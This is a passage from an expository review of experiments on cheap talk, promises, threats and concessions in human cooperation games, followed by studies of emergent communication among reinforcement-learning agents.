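Unrestricted talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points over the first condition. He and colleagues considered two main explanations besides social distance. A promise may commit the person who makes it, because people dislike breaking their word. Talk may also help people recognize a partner who is likely to cooperate ("type recognition"). This matters to conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate only if the partner does.

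Suppose a student values mutual cooperation as if it paid an extra 8 euros. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 16*p* and defecting is worth 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so the student cooperates when *p* is above 50%. If this student held the average estimates in the table, they would defect after a silent meeting and cooperate after a conversation, without having promised anything.

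To separate the two explanations, He and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They combined the three conditions without promises and calculated how often students cooperated at each level of confidence in their partner.
2. They took each student's estimate after unrestricted talk and looked up how often someone that confident would have cooperated without promises. The average was 62.4%.
3. Actual cooperation was 14.6 points higher, and they attributed this difference to students feeling bound by their own promises.
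4. They attributed the rest of the 56 points, about 74% of the total, to type recognition.

The journal version, *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (2017), also attributes the largest part of the increase to recognizing types and still finds no effect of social distance.

However, the 74% includes increases in confidence from any cause. A partner's promise can make a student more confident without revealing anything about the partner's character, because the student may expect the promise itself to change what the partner does. Allowing promises raised cooperation by 34 points, from 43% to 77%. He and colleagues attribute fewer than 15 of these points to people's own commitment and about 19 to greater confidence in the partner. Promises were therefore involved in well over half of the total increase, even though He and colleagues attribute only 26% of it to commitment.

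The calculation also depends on the estimates being sincere. Students gave them after choosing, so someone who had decided to defect might have claimed to expect the same from the partner as an excuse. Such excuses can't fully explain the estimates, because after unrestricted talk students gave much higher estimates for partners who really did cooperate than for those who defected.

### How well people read each other

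If people can tell who will cooperate, partners should make the same choice more often than chance would predict. After unrestricted talk, 82% of pairs made matching choices, compared with the 65% expected if they had chosen independently. After talk without promises, the figures were 58% and 51%, which was not a significant difference. The 16-point difference in estimates for that condition also fell just short of significance. Two minutes of conversation may reveal something about a partner even without promises, but the evidence is weak.

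Students' estimates did not depend on whether the partner was a woman or how attractive they found the partner, and neither reliably predicted cooperation after a conversation. Promises predicted cooperation much better. Of the 61 students who made a weak or strong promise, 54 cooperated, compared with 3 of the 13 who made none. The students who made promises may have been more cooperative to begin with, so this doesn't show how much the promises changed behaviour.

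Bershadskyy and colleagues used a computer to look for signs of free-riding in recorded video conversations. Groups of four talked for three minutes and then played ten rounds of a public-goods game. Contributions were so high that only the last round varied enough to study. Groups contributed more in that round if they had spoken more words, and if someone had said that they should contribute fully until the end. A program that analysed facial expressions to predict which groups would contribute fully did somewhat better than always guessing the most common outcome. Some of the signs it picked up were easy to see, since members of the less cooperative groups had stopped talking and were staring into space.

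People may also find it harder to read each other when the stakes are high. In two studies of television game shows cited by He and colleagues, contestants could talk freely before choosing, but neither study found a correlation between the contestants' choices.

### Agents without faces or voices

The chat-room experiments are the closest of these to communication between text-only agents, and they show that people who can't see or hear each other can still cooperate much more than people who can't communicate at all. But the students in the chat rooms knew that they were writing to other students, and the Brown students could see everyone in the room, though they didn't know who was in their group. They could guess from experience how many people like themselves would keep an agreement, while an agent that meets an unfamiliar program has no such basis for trust.

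Type recognition also requires a link between how a sender communicates and what it later does. A program trained only on its own reward may send the same friendly text whether or not it then cooperates, and if so, even an attentive listener would learn nothing from the text. A voice or an animated face wouldn't help if the program could control these just as easily.

The failure of bare numbers is harder to apply to machines. If the students mainly needed someone to explain the game, programs that can already calculate the payoffs might not need richer language. The students may instead have mainly needed to feel bound by an agreement, in which case richer language would do little for programs that lose nothing by breaking one. The experiments with people don't show which need mattered more. A record of past choices is useful in either case, and an agent can read one without seeing or hearing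 its partner.

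## Experiments on what people promise, threaten and concede

People propose plans, make promises, threaten each other and apologize, so letting them chat freely doesn't show which of these messages matters. Other experimenters have limited what people can say or sorted their messages by type.

### Announcing an action

The simplest message names the action the sender intends to take. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) tested such announcements in a game similar to the Stag Hunt. Each player could take a safe action worth 800 points whatever the other did, or a risky one worth 1,000 if both took it and nothing otherwise. The risky action is better only for a player who is more than 80% sure the other will take it too.

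*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports that in the last 11 of 22 rounds, pairs never reached the 1,000-point outcome without messages. They reached it 53% of the time when one player could make an announcement, and 90% of the time when both announced their plans at once. With a single announcement, the speaker still has to guess whether the listener believed it.

Letting a second player speak can also make coordination harder when the announcements may clash, as in the choice between the opera and the prize fight. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) ran an earlier experiment on that game and found, in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, that players coordinated best when only one of them could speak.

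Neither experiment tests Aumann's objection that a hunter who has settled on rabbits will still announce stag. In the 1992 game, a player who takes the safe action gets 800 whatever the other does, and so gains nothing by lying. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, by Clark, Kay and Sefton, reports experiments on two games with students at the University of Manchester. Game I had the 1992 payoffs. In Game II, a player who took the safe action earned more if the other took the risky one, and so had a reason to lie. Students played ten rounds on computers, each time with a different partner. In the sessions with messages, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose ..." before choosing. The average payoffs in the table are calculated from the reported frequencies.

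| | Game I | Game II |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action, if the other is also safe | 800 | 700 |
| Safe action, if the other takes the risk | 800 | 900 |
| Confidence needed to take the risk | 80% | 87.5% |
| Announcements that named the risky action | 86% | 81% |
| Agreements on the risky action that both kept | 137 of 148 | 32 of 130 |
| Both took the risk, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both took the risk, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
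| Average payoff without messages | 684 | 649 |
| Average payoff with messages | 886 | 638 |

Students made almost the same announcements in both games but acted on them very differently. In Game II, only half of those who had agreed to take the risk did so. Taking it made sense only if a student was at least 87.5% sure that the partner would too, so distrust was justified.

Messages still raised the share of risky choices in Game II from 19% to 42%. But the share of pairs in which only one student took the risk also rose, from 27% to 47%, and that student got nothing. The students therefore cooperated more without earning more.

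Clark and colleagues tried a third game, in which a player who chose the safe action preferred the other to do the same, so nobody had a reason to lie. Pairs kept 18 of their 25 agreements to choose the risky action. But about half of the announcements named the safe action, which paid 900 if both chose it. Students seem to have used honest messages to secure a good outcome instead of trying for a slightly better one.

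### Why two tests of Aumann's objection disagree

Charness found much more honesty at a university in Barcelona. One player in each pair marked a paper form that read "I intend to play [A or B]", and the other read it before both chose. He used three versions of the Stag Hunt, with required confidence levels of 67%, 83% and 87.5%, and got similar results in all three. He also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma, and sessions where the sender chose an action before filling in the form.

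| | Senders who announced cooperation | Share of these who cooperated | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, no message | – | – | 16% |
| Stag Hunt, message before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag Hunt, choice before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

Different payoffs don't explain why the results from Barcelona and Manchester conflict. When Charness used the payoffs from Game II with 24 of his own students, the sender announced the risky action in all 120 pairings, and both players took it in 101 of them. Two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one, players may take a handwritten mark more seriously than a keystroke, and the two groups of students may have had different expectations of their partners. Charness doesn't claim to know which of these matters.

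Once either pattern had started, players' expectations could have sustained it. In Barcelona, more than 90% of players cooperated after a cooperative announcement, so cooperating was the better choice even in the riskiest version. In Manchester, only about 50% did, so playing safe was better. Aumann was right that these payoffs don't guarantee an honest announcement, but Charness's results show that listeners may still have good reason to believe one.

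Joseph Farrell had suggested that Aumann's argument is more convincing when the speaker has already chosen an action. The students played in groups of six. In the sessions with the reversed order, two of the six groups cooperated almost all the time, two soon stopped cooperating, and two were still divided after ten rounds.

A dislike of lying can't by itself explain the cooperation in Barcelona, because the students lied freely in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Of the 71 senders who announced cooperation in that game, only 7 cooperated, and only 6 of their partners did. Messages containing only numbers also failed in the experiment at Brown. *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas* (Hoenow and Pourviseh, 2024) describes similar failures in two other public-goods experiments. In one of them, by Wilson and Sell, people who had to signal their intended contributions gave less than people who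 couldn't communicate.

### Promises in people's own words

People may take a promise more seriously when they write it themselves. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested this with a one-shot trust game. Player A can stay out, which gives both players $5, or join a project with player B. If A joins, B can either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or cooperate and take $10, which gives A a 5/6 chance of $12 and otherwise nothing. If A joins and gets nothing, A therefore can't tell whether B cheated or was unlucky.

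In some sessions, one player could first write the other a message. Charness and Dufwenberg also tried a version where staying out paid each player $7, which made joining less attractive.

| | A joined | B chose to cooperate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out pays $5, no message | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| Staying out pays $5, message from B | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| Staying out pays $5, message from A | 67% | 39% | 26% |
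| Staying out pays $7, no message | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| Staying out pays $7, message from B | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Messages helped when they came from B, the player who could make a useful promise. Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who promised to cooperate did so, compared with 33% of those who sent a different message or none. This 46-point gap overstates the effect of promising, because people who already planned to cooperate were probably more likely to promise. The chance to send a message raised cooperation among all Bs from 34% to 57%, and this 23-point increase is a better estimate of the channel's effect.

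Charness and Dufwenberg explain the effect by guilt aversion, a dislike of letting others down. Suppose B thinks that A expects cooperation with probability τ, and so expects to get 10τ dollars on average. B's guilt from taking the $14 is then equivalent to losing 10γτ dollars, where γ measures how sensitive B is to guilt. Cheating brings B an extra $4, so B cooperates if 10γτ is more than 4. With γ = 0.6 and τ = 0.5, the guilt is equivalent to losing $3, and B cheats. If a promise raises τ to 0.8, the equivalent loss rises to $4.80, and B cooperates.

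Bs who cooperated thought that As expected more of them, as this theory predicts. When staying out paid $5 and B could write, Bs who cooperated guessed on average that As put the chance of cooperation at 73%, compared with 45% among Bs who didn't. But people who intend to cooperate may assume that others can tell. Bs might also behave well because the experimenter is watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure designed to rule this out, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

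### Keeping one's word or meeting expectations

A promise usually both commits the speaker and raises the listener's expectations. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated these effects by changing some partners after they had talked. In his experiment, 192 students in Jena played eight rounds based on B's choice from the trust game, with euros instead of dollars, and never met the same person twice.

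1. Two students exchanged short messages, and most promised to cooperate if they got to choose.
2. A random draw gave one of them the choice between keeping 14 euros and cooperating.
3. Half of the choosers got a new partner. They knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation, but the partner didn't know whether a switch had occurred.
4. The choosers made their decisions and guessed what their partners expected.

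Switched partners who had received a promise from someone else expected about as much as unswitched partners, so the switch shouldn't matter if people keep promises only to avoid disappointing others. The table shows how often choosers cooperated.

| | Same partner | New partner, promised cooperation by someone else | New partner, promised nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser had promised to cooperate | 73% | 54% | 52% |
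| Chooser had made no promise | 52% | 54% | 56% |

Choosers who had promised to cooperate did so much more often if they were still paired with the person they had promised. They knew that a new partner might be relying on someone else's promise, but this made no measurable difference. Choosers who had made no promise treated old and new partners alike, so having chatted with the partner doesn't explain the result either. This comparison is weaker, though, because few students made no promise, and that was their own choice.

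Guilt aversion may still play some part. Choosers who thought their partner expected more were more likely to cooperate, even after Vanberg controlled for promises and switching, though he notes that this could again reflect people assuming that others can predict them. His main result supports the model in which a player loses *g* points by breaking its own promise. It also suggests that a promise has much less effect when the decision passes to someone who didn't make the promise.

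Hoenow and Pourviseh's public-goods experiment with 216 villagers in Namibia gives similar evidence. Discussing the game before playing increased contributions, but barely changed what people expected the other members to contribute. The discussions also improved people's understanding of the game, but this didn't explain the higher contributions. The researchers therefore suspect that the villagers felt obliged to keep commitments they had made. Groups that talked about something else before they heard about the game contributed more than groups that didn't talk, but less than groups that discussed the game.

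He and his colleagues reached a different conclusion in Amsterdam, where students became much more confident in their partners after talking, and most of the extra cooperation was associated with this confidence. The two results may be compatible, because the Amsterdam students were mostly strangers and the villagers often knew each other. In Namibia, both kinds of conversation helped mainly when the group members weren't already close.

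Players can cooperate without exchanging promises. In *Leading by Words* (Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser, 2009), one member of each four-person group sent the others a text message before a public-goods game. The leader could explain the game and propose a rule, as in the chat rooms at Brown, but couldn't make threats or offer side payments, and the others couldn't reply. Each member had 25 points per round to keep or contribute. With these messages, the median of the groups' average contributions was the full 25. Messages also raised contributions in groups that played only once, so selfish players building a reputation for later rounds can't fully explain the effect.

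### The trucking game

The best-known experiment on threats appears to show that they do harm. In 1960, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss paired telephone-company employees and had each one run an imaginary trucking firm. A player earned 60 cents per trip, minus a cent per second of travel. The short route had a one-lane stretch where the two trucks could block each other, and the long route guaranteed a loss. Players did best by taking turns on the short route.

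Some players also had a gate that could close the short route to the other truck. Over 20 trips, pairs without gates made a joint profit of about $2. Pairs lost about $4 when one player had a gate and almost $9 when both did. According to PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023), players did better when only the other player had a gate than when both did. Deutsch's summary, *The Face of Bargaining* (1961), reports that players found it hardest to agree when both could threaten, and could maximize their payoffs only when neither could.

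In *Studies of interpersonal bargaining* (1962), Deutsch and Krauss then added an intercom. When talking was optional, most players said little and did no better. When the experimenters required them to talk on every trip, results improved if only one player had a gate, but not if both did.

But a gate is a way to harm the other player, not a message, so pairs with gates were playing a different game from pairs without them. The 1960 experiment therefore can't show the effect of saying "I'll close my gate unless you back up." Players without gates could also threaten each other by refusing to reverse out of the one-lane stretch. And because the money was imaginary, players who wanted to avoid looking weak could do so without losing real money.

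In the 1962 experiment, an open intercom was of little use to people who could already hurt each other and had not agreed whose turn it was. They could have used it to arrange turns, but they could also use it to argue.

### Threats to punish cheating

A threat is more persuasive if the speaker has carried out earlier ones. In 1969, Joann Horai and James Tedeschi had participants play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a programmed opponent, which occasionally threatened to deduct points unless they cooperated on the next move. Depending on the condition, it punished 10%, 50% or 90% of refusals, and the penalty was 5, 10 or 20 points. People gave in more often when the opponent carried out more of its threats and when the penalty was larger. The average loss per refusal is 2 points when a 20-point penalty follows 10% of refusals and 4.5 points when a 5-point penalty follows 90%, so a smaller penalty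 can be the stronger deterrent if it is imposed more often.

This experiment shows how to make someone comply, but not whether threats help both sides. David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn studied that question in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (2014). Participants played a two-stage game. In the first stage, two firms set prices, and each could gain by undercutting the other. The second stage was a coordination game with better and worse equilibria, so players could punish undercutting by moving to a worse one. This threat is credible because a player who expects the other to move there does best to move there too.

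Participants who could chat freely before the first stage colluded more. Threats to punish cheating were the most effective messages, and promises to collude also helped. When Cooper and Kühn replaced free chat with a limited set of messages, players could still make threats but didn't make credible ones. As in the public-goods experiments, people seem to have needed their own words to explain how a plan would work.

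Cooper and Kühn also let some pairs talk again between the two stages, which made collusion more successful. Farrell and Maskin's theory suggests that this should weaken collusion, because a cheater can propose to skip a punishment that hurts both sides. One likely reason for the result is that cheated players used the second conversation to scold the cheater, which was unpleasant enough to discourage cheating. A scolding would not deter a program that only maximizes its score, so the theory's prediction may hold better for such programs than for people.

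### Why threats hurt in one experiment and helped in the other

Deutsch and Krauss gave players a new way to harm each other, but players in Cooper and Kühn's collusion game could punish cheating whether or not they talked. A player who made a threat in that game only announced how they would use an option that both players already had.

The threats also served different purposes. A trucker who closed a gate was usually trying to make the other give way, which meant waiting while the rival profited. A colluding firm threatened to punish its partner for departing from a plan that benefited both firms, though not their customers. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who believes a grim-trigger threat does better by cooperating if the relationship is likely to last, so it has no reason to resent the demand.

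A threat of this kind also works without anyone being punished, as long as both players understand what would trigger the punishment. Truckers often lacked this understanding and closed their gates as part of the struggle over who would go first. The other player could then retaliate by closing a gate or blocking the road, which used up more time and money.

Giving people a new power to harm each other can support cooperation if they use it to punish cheating. In the experiment at Brown, students contributed more when they could pay to reduce each other's earnings, even if they couldn't communicate. The trucking game therefore shows what can happen when people are able to harm each other before they have an agreement to enforce, not that threats are harmful in general.

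### Offers to end a conflict

If both sides are already defecting, a promise to cooperate may sound like a trick. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to escape this problem, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT:

1. One side announces a small concession and explains that it wants to reduce tension.
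2. It carries out the concession on schedule, in a way that the other side can verify.
3. It invites the other side to respond but doesn't make the concession conditional on a response.
4. It continues with further concessions for a while even if the other side does nothing.
5. It keeps enough strength to retaliate if the other side takes advantage.

Svenn Lindskold reviewed the experimental evidence for this plan in 1978 and found it largely favourable. In his reading, announcements helped when the speaker followed through, so they made a concession easier to interpret but couldn't replace it. Much of the evidence came from students playing against an opponent whose moves the experimenters had scripted. Such experiments show how people respond to steady conciliation, but not whether a real opponent would keep it up while losing points.

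In Charness's Prisoner's Dilemma, friendly words had no such record behind them. Senders kept announcing cooperation and then defecting, and their partners learned to expect defection. The senders were making new announcements to changing partners, not trying to end a particular conflict, but people would have the same reason to doubt a conciliatory message.

We can use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to work out what an announcement adds to a concession. Suppose both players have been defecting and the continuation probability is 0.8, so each expects 85 points if nothing changes. A decides to cooperate for one round and to continue only if B responds.

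- If A says nothing, B can respond only in the next round. A gets nothing now, then expects 0.8 × 150 = 120 points if B responds and 0.8 × 85 = 68 if it doesn't. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of a response is above 17/52, or about 33%.
- If A announces the concession, B can respond in the same round. A then expects 150 points if B responds and 68 if it doesn't, so the chance needs to be only about 21%.

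An announcement also gives B a chance to take advantage of A. If B defects once more and A then goes back to defecting, B expects 37 + 68 = 105 points, compared with 150 from accepting the offer. B therefore does better to accept, provided that A would really go back to defecting. This is why Osgood wanted the conciliatory side to remain able to retaliate.

People also make concessions without announcing them. In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2023), David Cooper and John Kagel had teams of two play against other teams and recorded teammates' discussions between moves, which the opposing team couldn't read. As the teams gained experience, cooperation grew mainly because some teams cooperated first in the hope that their opponents would follow. This shows that people sometimes use a costly move to communicate an offer, though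 it doesn't show what a message to the opponents would have added.

Promises, threats and concessions also differ in who loses when they fail. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the listener loses by believing a false promise, both players lose when the speaker carries out a threat, and the speaker loses when a concession gets no response. A concession is more convincing than a promise but riskier to make, because the speaker must give something up before the listener responds.

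The three kinds of message also suit different situations. A promise can work in a single encounter between people who dislike breaking their word, but a threat to defect later can work only if there is a later round. In Cooper and Kühn's game, which had a later stage, threats worked better than promises. However, people may carry out threats less reliably than they keep promises. When participants in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment threatened a language model, they followed through only about half the time.

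### When actions are hard to observe

One conversation may be enough to sustain cooperation if players can see clearly what everyone did. Koukoumelis and colleagues found that a single message before the first of ten rounds worked about as well as a new message before every round. Other experiments have given mixed results, and in some, cooperation declined when people had fewer chances to talk.

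Imperfect monitoring gives players more to talk about after the game has started. Suppose A is 90% sure that B cooperated, then receives a signal that B defected. If signals are correct 90% of the time, a true report of defection has probability 0.1 × 0.9 and a false alarm has probability 0.9 × 0.1. These are equal, so A should now put the chance that B defected at 50%.

B can then write, "I cooperated. The signal must have been wrong." If every cooperator would say this and half the defectors would admit defecting, the chance that B defected falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If all defectors would make the same claim, it stays at 1/2. The message therefore helps only if some people would rather admit to defecting than lie.

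In 2017, Antonio Arechar, Anna Dreber, Drew Fudenberg and David Rand had participants play a repeated game in which the computer sometimes carried out the opposite of the action they chose. With each action, players could send a message about what they had intended, so someone whose cooperation was switched to defection could say so. Most people were honest even though nobody could check. The messages increased cooperation when it brought large gains but reduced it when the gains were small. Arechar and his colleagues concluded that talk helps only where people already have a selfish reason to cooperate.

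Dvorak and Fehrler gave people free-form chat instead, and compared a conversation before the first round with one before every round. Anwar and Georgalos report that chat before the first round raised cooperation by 53 percentage points under the most accurate monitoring, and that chat before every round raised it further. Explicit proposals that both should cooperate accounted for most of the effect. Later conversations let people try again when their first agreement was incomplete or someone hadn't replied. Repeated talk mattered more when monitoring was noisier. In their 2018 working paper, Dvorak and Fehrler found that cooperation remained stable only if people could talk before every round. Participants also told each other what they had observed, as the theory of cross-checked reports assumes.

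Repeated conversation changed how people responded to apparent defections. Dvorak and Fehrler estimated from people's choices that 94% to 100% of them used lenient and forgiving strategies when they could talk before every round, depending on the monitoring. Lenient players don't punish the first defection they see, and forgiving players return to cooperation after punishing. This helps when signals are wrong 10% of the time, because a false signal of defection would soon end cooperation between two grim-trigger players.

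Balliet's comparison of talk before and during play pooled many kinds of experiment, so it may have hidden such differences. Talking during a game should matter most when people need to clear up an error or repair an agreement, and less when everyone can see that the first agreement is holding.

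## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

The reward learners described earlier kept a separate table entry for every combination of state and message, which becomes impractical when an agent sees images or faces thousands of situations. A neural network instead calculates its choices from numerical weights. Between 2018 and 2023, several research groups gave such networks a message channel and tested whether they would use it.

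### How a network gets a channel

At each step, the network takes in what the agent observes and the latest messages from the other agents. It outputs one set of probabilities for the possible actions and another for the symbols the agent can send, and the agent samples one action and one symbol.

Many of these experiments train the agents with a rule called REINFORCE. This rule makes an agent more likely to repeat choices that brought a positive reward (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*). If an agent earns a large reward after sending symbol 3 and keeping all the strawberries, it becomes more likely to do both again, even if the symbol had no effect on the reward.

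Some systems let agents exchange continuous values during training instead of discrete symbols. The listener's errors can then pass back through the message and adjust the sender's weights directly, which makes a code easier to learn. But this effectively joins the agents into one large network, so it would train a sender to help the listener even when the sender would earn more by misleading it. With discrete symbols and separate rewards, each agent has to treat the others as part of an environment that changes as they learn.

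A channel can therefore go unused because the agents' incentives rule out any informative code or because training fails to produce one. Better training can help only in the second case, and changing the agents' goals may not help there.

### Bargaining over hidden preferences

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent valued each type of item from 0 to 10 and knew only its own values. The agents took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal, and both got nothing if they ran out of turns. The researchers varied the number of turns at random, because with a fixed limit of ten, one agent learned to wait until the end and make a lopsided final offer.

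The agents had two possible channels. The proposal channel showed an agent its partner's proposal, which was binding if accepted. The symbol channel carried non-binding strings of arbitrary symbols. When the proposal channel was closed, agents still made proposals, but their partners had to accept or refuse without seeing them.

In one game, there were five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued them at 8, 7 and 1 points each, and agent B at 8, 3 and 2. A first asked for three peppers, four cherries and four strawberries, although there was only one strawberry. By the fourth turn, B was asking for four peppers and one cherry. If A accepted, A would get 37 points and B 35, for a total of 72 out of a possible 77.

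Cao and colleagues compared pairs of self-interested agents, in which each agent received only its own points, with pairs of prosocial agents, in which each received the pair's total. The table shows what share of the highest possible total each kind of pair earned, averaged over 20 training runs.

| Open channels | Self-interested | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
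| Proposals and symbols | 0.87 | 0.92 |

With only the proposal channel open, the middle half of the self-interested agents' results ran from 0.81 to 0.95, the same range as with both channels, so the symbols seem to have added little. These agents mostly repeated a single symbol. When they couldn't see proposals, which agent took everything varied at random.

Prosocial agents used the symbols. Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to guess each agent's hidden values from the messages. It was right 81% of the time for prosocial agent B but only 26% for prosocial agent A, compared with 20% for guessing without any information. B had learned to report its values, and A had learned to use them. For self-interested agents, the program was right only 21% to 25% of the time.

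The researchers concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, but the symbols-only test was very hard for self-interested agents. An agent whose partner can't see its proposal does best to claim everything, whatever it has said, so no training method could make a message such as "I'm leaving you the strawberries" credible. The test with both channels is more informative, because visible offers made a deal possible and the agents could have used symbols to reach a better one.

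Prosocial agents also did worse with both channels than with symbols alone, although they had no conflict of interest. Cao and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to rely on the proposals, which had a meaning from the start, before they could develop a code for the symbols.

In another experiment, they trained one agent with a community of ten partners, some self-interested and some prosocial. Name tags mainly helped a self-interested agent exploit the others. When it moved first, used only proposals and faced a community with one prosocial member, the share of its possible points that it won against that member rose from 0.81 to 0.96. Prosocial agents didn't benefit consistently. An agent that makes itself recognizable may therefore be easier for a self-interested partner to exploit.

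### Communication in proportion to shared interest

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) challenged the idea that agents with conflicting goals can't learn to communicate. It used a sender-receiver game in which each party wants the receiver to choose a particular point on a circle. The angle between the two points, called the bias, ranges from 0° when the parties want the same thing to 180° when their interests are opposed.

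The messages conveyed less information as the bias grew, and almost none at 120° and above. At smaller biases, agents with partly conflicting goals learned to communicate through ordinary reward learning. This result fits the theory of biased senders better than it fits the interpretation of Cao and colleagues, who took the theory to imply that any definite divergence of interests should end communication.

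Suppose each party's loss is the distance in degrees between its preferred point and the receiver's choice. Without information, the receiver can only guess, so each party's expected loss is 90°. If the receiver learns exactly where its own preferred point is, it loses nothing and the sender's loss equals the bias. Full disclosure therefore benefits the sender only if the bias is below 90°.

At 120°, both would still gain from a compromise halfway between their preferred points, where each would lose only 60 points. But cheap talk can't hold the receiver to that compromise, and a receiver that knew enough to find the halfway point could also go straight to its own preferred point. The sender would then lose 120 points instead of the 90 it expects from saying nothing.

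The paper also distinguishes communication from manipulation, in which the sender uses messages to gain at the receiver's expense, as Cai and Wang's senders did when interests differed most. A researcher who measures only how much a message changes the receiver's behaviour would miss this difference.

*Emergent Communication under Competition* returned to the bargaining game but could not reproduce the earlier result for the symbol channel. It also found that agent A, which moved first, learned to hide its proposal. Changing the rule for ending a negotiation let both agents gain from communicating, and they learned to do so. The 2018 experiment therefore doesn't rule out self-interested agents learning to communicate, but the game has to give both of them a reason to.

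### Rewarding messages that change behaviour

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied groups of five agents in two games that resemble social dilemmas played out over time. In both, an agent earned a point for each apple it collected. In Cleanup, apples grew only if some agents cleaned a river, and an agent couldn't collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grew back more slowly when few were left nearby, so picking them too fast could destroy the supply. Agents could also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

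Each agent sent one symbol per step to all the others. When the points an agent earned were the only training signal for its messages, its symbols had almost no measurable relation to what listeners did next.

Jaques and colleagues then added a reward for influence. For each message *m*, they compared the listener's probability of taking each action *a* with its average probability over all the messages the speaker might have sent:

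influence = Σ *p*(*a* | *m*) ln [*p*(*a* | *m*) / *p*(*a*)]

Suppose a speaker sends two symbols equally often. The listener cleans the river with probability 0.9 after the first symbol and 0.1 after the second, so its average probability of cleaning is 0.5. The speaker's influence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the listener behaves the same way after both symbols, the influence is zero.

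For most of training, groups with this reward learned faster and collected more than groups with an ordinary channel. Their final scores were 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for groups without a channel. These scores come from five training runs with the best settings the researchers found. The researchers excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because the group's total rises when fewer agents compete for apples.

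Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages should benefit the listener, because the listener acts only to earn points for itself and can ignore useless messages. Agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But some agents may have learned better, which could have made them both more responsive to messages and better at collecting apples. A learning listener can also follow messages that harm it, as some of Condorelli and Furlan's receivers did.

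Repeated interaction may also have kept speakers honest, because a speaker that misled its listeners would have lost influence over them. Jaques and colleagues caution that this might not hold when agents meet only once.

The influence reward also means that messages are no longer strictly cheap talk for the speaker, which now earns reward when others respond. In a simpler test without messages, one agent could open a box to release another but gained no apples by doing so. It never opened the box when its reward was apples alone, but did so 88% of the time with the influence reward. The influence reward can therefore change an agent's goals, and better group results in Cleanup and Harvest could come from this change, not only from agents learning to use a channel that already suited their interests.

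Agents also found ways to communicate through their actions. In a version of Cleanup without symbols, the agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going after an apple. The other agents could tell from its movements whether there were apples they couldn't see.

### Signals that nobody uses

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed that a message can predict what its sender will do even if the listener ignores it. They defined two separate properties:

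- **Positive signalling:** an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does.
- **Positive listening:** at least one message would make an agent behave differently than it would if it received a blank one.

In one study, researchers trained pairs of agents on games whose payoffs changed at random every round. Both agents could see the full payoff table. The agents exchanged symbols and then acted at the same time. The researchers measured positive signalling by how much an agent's symbol revealed about its own next action, where zero means it revealed nothing.

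| | Two actions each | Eight actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Normal messages | 0.202 | 0.541 |
| Listener receives random symbols instead | 0.198 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.020 |

When the listener received random symbols in place of the sender's, the sender's symbols could not affect it, but they still predicted the sender's own actions about as well as before. This happened because the sender's network used the same internal layers to choose actions and symbols. Those layers learned to separate situations by the action they called for, so even an untrained message output reflected the planned action. The effect nearly disappeared when messages and actions had separate networks.

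Lowe and colleagues measured listening by changing the message while keeping the situation fixed, then checking whether the listener's action probabilities changed. The message made almost no difference in 89% of the games with two actions and in nearly all of those with eight. One reason is that the messages were redundant, since a separate program could predict the other agent's action almost as well from the payoffs alone.

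Accidental signals could still matter, because an outside observer reading the channel could use them to predict what the sender will do, even though the intended listener has never learned to.

A common way to test whether agents listen to messages is to switch off the channel after training and see whether performance drops. But Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may perform worse just because it is getting unfamiliar input. Another measure, which Jaques and colleagues used, checks whether listeners tend to take particular actions after particular symbols. This can miss listening if the right response depends on the situation. Suppose a listener can always tell from the messages what its partner will do and responds correctly, but the payoffs make action 1 the right response half the time and action 2 the other half. On average, its actions would appear unrelated to the messages. Jaques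 and colleagues' finding that listeners barely reacted to ordinary cheap talk may therefore understate how much they listened. The influence reward doesn't have this problem, because it compares different messages in the same situation.

Even when agents do use their messages, the messages may not mean what a human would expect. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a study in which agents learned to identify photographs of objects for each other. The agents did almost as well when the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise. Their symbols probably referred to simple visual differences between two images rather than to categories such as "dog" or "car".

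### Finding the channel

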